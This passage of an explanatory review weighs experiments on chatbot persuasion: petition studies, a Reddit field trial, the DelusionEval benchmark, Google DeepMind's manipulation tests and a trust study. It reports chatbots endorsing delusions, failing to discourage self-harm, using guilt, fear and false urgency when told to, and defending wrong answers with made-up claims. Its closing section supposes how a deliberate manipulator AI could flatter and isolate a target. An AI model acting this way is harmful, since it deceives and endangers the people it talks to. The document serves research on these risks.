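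A company that built a political bias into a popular assistant wouldn't need to recruit an audience. Kalla's trial of stealth persuasion is the best evidence on this danger. In that trial, eight weeks of use moved opinion by about one percentage point, which would matter only in a close vote.

### Do changes of opinion predict action?

Most persuasion experiments measure opinions, so they can predict what a chatbot could get people to do only if the conversations that change more minds also lead to more action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 14,779 British adults, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026). Several of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

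Participants talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot that tried to get them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. The researchers told the chatbot not to reveal this purpose. A control group talked about something neutral, such as recycling. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

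The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the 2025 experiment and by 19.7 points in the 2026 one. But the chatbots that changed opinions most weren't the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in 2025, and 0.18 across eight persuasive strategies in 2026.

Those correlations are weak evidence by themselves. With so few conditions, their 95 per cent intervals run from roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. The result for factual arguments is more convincing. In the 2026 experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion of the petition, but it added the fewest signatures (16.2 points). Helping people plan when and how to act added 21.2 points, and a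 chatbot free to combine all the strategies added 23.7.

Part of the explanation may be that the conversations affected people differently. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the difference between winning voters over and getting existing supporters to act. The second is somewhat like the crisis cases, where a chatbot affirms what a user already thinks and the user then acts on it.

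Signing a petition takes a minute or two, so the study can't show how many people a chatbot could persuade to empty a savings account. People in crisis cases did much more drastic things, but in most cases nobody had chosen the act in advance. The cases are good evidence that extreme acts can follow long conversations with a chatbot, but they give little indication of how often someone could use one to bring about a particular act.

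### A field experiment on Reddit

Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle to using AI in this way is getting people to talk with it at all. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had to recruit people without paying them. They worked with the moderators of seven Reddit forums to find users who had just had a comment removed that an automated classifier also rated as toxic, and invited them to talk with a chatbot about their behaviour online. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 893 of the 7,393 invited users (about 12 per cent) agreed.

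The researchers randomly assigned these volunteers to one of five chatbots or to a control group that had no conversation. Some of the chatbots told stories or appealed to the forum's norms, while others asked open questions, for instance about something the user had done online and wasn't proud of. Many conversations seemed to go well. Of those with open questions, 34 per cent included some self-reflection, and one user called the exchange cathartic and promised to spread less toxicity.

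Over the next month, none of the chatbots had a detectable effect on how much users posted, how toxic their comments were or how many of their comments moderators removed. Users who had reflected on their behaviour didn't clearly improve more than those who hadn't.

The experiment differed from the laboratory studies in several ways, so it doesn't prove that laboratory effects disappear in ordinary life. The chatbots tried to change a habit instead of an opinion, and users sent three messages or fewer in half the conversations. The researchers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much older than the models in the petition study. Foote and colleagues also point out that most people who post toxic comments do so rarely, which leaves little behaviour to improve. The users with the worst records tended to have hostile conversations.

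The researchers didn't measure opinions either, so the chatbots may have changed some minds without changing what people did. The experiment is still a reason for caution about chat logs. If a sincere promise to a chatbot can be a poor predictor of what someone does next, a threat or a grand plan in a crisis case may be too.

### DelusionEval

Crisis cases are the better guide to unintended harm among vulnerable users, which experiments seldom record. The cases can show which replies are dangerous, but not how often those replies lead to harm. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built a test for new models, starting with the chat logs of 18 people who had reported delusions and psychological harm. The logs came from the collection used in the earlier log study.

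The researchers removed identifying details and selected 589 conversation excerpts of up to 20 messages each. After each user message, they gave the model under test the real conversation so far and asked it for the next reply. They then continued with the real transcript instead of the model's reply, so every model responded to the same messages. GPT-5.1 scored the replies for 16 behaviours, including endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic interest and discouraging self-harm. The table gives the share of replies that showed behaviours from each of three groups.

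| Model | Delusional | Relationship | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original conversations | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | under 1% |

The percentages are far higher than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers chose passages in which the original chatbot had shown the behaviour. Selecting passages this way also produces regression to the mean, which helps explain why GPT-4o did better the second time, although it had written most of the original replies. But Moore and colleagues note that the test may underestimate the danger because it leaves out parts of the real product, such as memory of other conversations.

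Newer and larger models weren't always safer. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behaviours in 27.0 per cent of its replies, twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model could also do well on one behaviour and badly on another. A small version of Qwen had one of the lowest rates of delusional replies, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0 per cent of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2 per cent for GPT-5.4.

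When the researchers gave a model 350 more messages from the earlier conversation, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. This result quantifies the problem with long conversations that OpenAI had admitted.

Moore and colleagues don't report checking the scores against later harm and, as in the earlier log study, they had no conversations from unharmed users for comparison. The scoring is also uncertain because the paper's figure for agreement with human raters comes from that earlier study, which used a different model for scoring. Moore and colleagues warn that a good result doesn't make a model clinically safe.

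A company with access to its users' records could check whether DelusionEval scores predict crises by comparing crisis rates among people who moved early from GPT-4o to a model like GPT-5.4 and similar people who moved later. DelusionEval is a good way to find dangerous replies, but its ability to forecast injuries remains untested until someone makes such a comparison.

### How developers test for manipulation

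Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. When a model reaches such a threshold, the company must assess whether its safeguards are adequate before releasing the model to the public. According to the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably follow. The company calls the threshold exploratory. It also classes manipulation as large-scale misuse, so a chatbot that harmed one man by agreeing with him would probably not count.

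Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model for at least five turns. The researchers measured participants' opinions and small commitments, such as whether they would give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement. The funds and supplements were fictitious because the researchers considered causing real harm indefensible.

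One version of the model was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear and false urgency. Another was given a hidden goal but told not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, the first version used manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies and the second in 8.8 per cent, yet the two were about equally effective. The first version did better on one of the four outcomes in the investment studies, and it persuaded more people to switch their preference between supplements. How often a model uses manipulative tactics therefore doesn't reliably predict how much influence it will have.

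King (2026), announcing the work for Google DeepMind, described it as a validated toolkit for measuring manipulation in the real world. That description goes further than the studies do, because each study was a single session with paid volunteers, while the threshold covers changes over the course of a person's interactions with a model, which could last for months. Results also varied by country, with India differing from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

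Another approach is to test whether a model will even try to persuade people of something harmful. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to do so on extreme subjects such as radicalization, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. A model that refuses is harder for an amateur to misuse, but its refusals don't show how persuasive it would be if someone removed its safeguards.

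| Test | Length of conversation | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | One session of at least five turns | Paid volunteers |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (petitions) | One session of about five turns | Paid volunteers |
| Moore and colleagues (DelusionEval) | Up to 20 messages, with hundreds more in some tests | Replayed messages from people who reported harm |
| OpenAI's self-harm tests | Long | Simulated |

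Tests with real people are short and don't seek out vulnerable users, but the tests that cover long conversations or vulnerable users don't include a real person who can react to the model's replies. A developer could therefore pass a model on all of them without learning how it affects a vulnerable person over several weeks.

### Trust in an assistant that keeps being wrong

Persuasion experiments and crisis cases are both weakest as evidence of how well an AI could deliberately manipulate one person over months. It would have to keep that person's trust while giving bad advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested a short version of this. Psychology students answered puzzles about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed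 it to make things up.

On the first four puzzles, the model always defended the correct answer with some students and the wrong answer with others. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback. On the fifth puzzle, the model always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often it persuaded the student.

| Fifth puzzle | Feedback | After four correct answers | After four wrong answers |
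|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student was confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student was confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, a model that had argued for four wrong answers in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time, and the difference between 38 and 48 per cent could be due to chance. Feedback made people more careful, but even then the unreliable model persuaded most of those who were unsure. Students who noticed its errors couldn't tell why it made them, and rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception about equally likely.

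People in the crisis cases often lack feedback too, because they can't look up the right answer about a secret mission or a family plot. But Allan Brooks got an outside opinion from Gemini, and his belief collapsed. If the puzzle results apply to such beliefs, a manipulator would want to keep the target away from anyone who could check the chatbot's claims.

The results may not carry over outside the experiments. The puzzles had no bearing on the students' lives, and in the experiment where Jones and colleagues first gave feedback, the average conversation lasted 1.2 minutes. Someone may accept a chatbot's answer about physics and still reject its advice about whom to trust. The study is good evidence that people can overlook repeated deception, but it didn't test whether a chatbot could lead someone step by step to an act they would have refused at the start.

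### From accidental harm to deliberate manipulation

The argument for treating crisis cases as a warning about deliberate manipulation is that if chatbots can contribute to deaths when nobody intends harm, a system designed to cause harm could do much more. It could pick out lonely or frightened people, agree with them until they trusted it, learn which messages worked on each of them, and never suggest that they see a doctor. One chatbot in the log study convinced a user that others wanted to suppress the user's discovery, and a manipulator could deliberately use the same story to isolate someone.

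In the trust study, Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely linked to successful persuasion, although they didn't randomize it. Agreement and flattery may therefore help steer people as well as please them.

Sceptics can answthat a chatbot can agree with users without being able to steer them. When it agrees, the user decides what to do, but a manipulator needs the user to do something specific. Suppose constant agreement leads 100 of every million heavy users to do something dangerous, and one in 100 of those acts is what a manipulator wants. Agreement alone then produces the desired act once per million users, and the manipulator can't choose who does it. That might satisfy someone who wants random violence, but it is useless to someone who needs a password from one engineer. To get the password, the chatbot would at some point have to push the engineer to do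 something he doesn't want to do, and it could lose his trust.

The few relevant experiments tend to support the sceptics. Akbulut and colleagues found that instructing Gemini to manipulate people added little to its influence, and in Kalla's trial, eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot barely changed opinions. But Kalla's chatbot raised its subject only when the conversation led there naturally, and Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini a set of standard tactics. A skilled manipulator would use whatever worked on the particular person, including true facts.

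In the petition study, chatbots got people to perform an act that someone else had chosen, mainly when they were already sympathetic. A manipulator might therefore do best by looking for people who are already close to doing what it wants. Crisis cases are a reasonable guide to how badly such a person could be hurt, but a poor guide to how much control the manipulator would have over someone who isn't already inclined to act.

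A harmless experiment could test for that control. Volunteers would talk with a chatbot for several weeks and then choose one of four unfamiliar hobbies to try for free. The researchers would secretly draw one hobby at random for each person. In one group, the chatbot would only agree with people. In a second, it would agree with them while steering them towards the drawn hobby, and in a third, it would openly argue for that hobby. Participants would agree beforehand to possible deception and learn the details afterwards.

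About a quarter of people who talk to the chatbot that only agrees should pick the drawn hobby by chance. If 40 per cent picked it with the steering chatbot, and clearly fewer did so with open argument, that would support the view that agreement can give a chatbot power over what people choose. About 150 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 25 to 40 per cent, though comparing steering with open argument could take more. If people trusted the steering chatbot just as much but still picked the hobby only about a quarter of the time, the result would favour the sceptics.

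Complete logs from crisis cases would also strengthen the warning if they showed that chatbots often talked users into plans the users had at first rejected.
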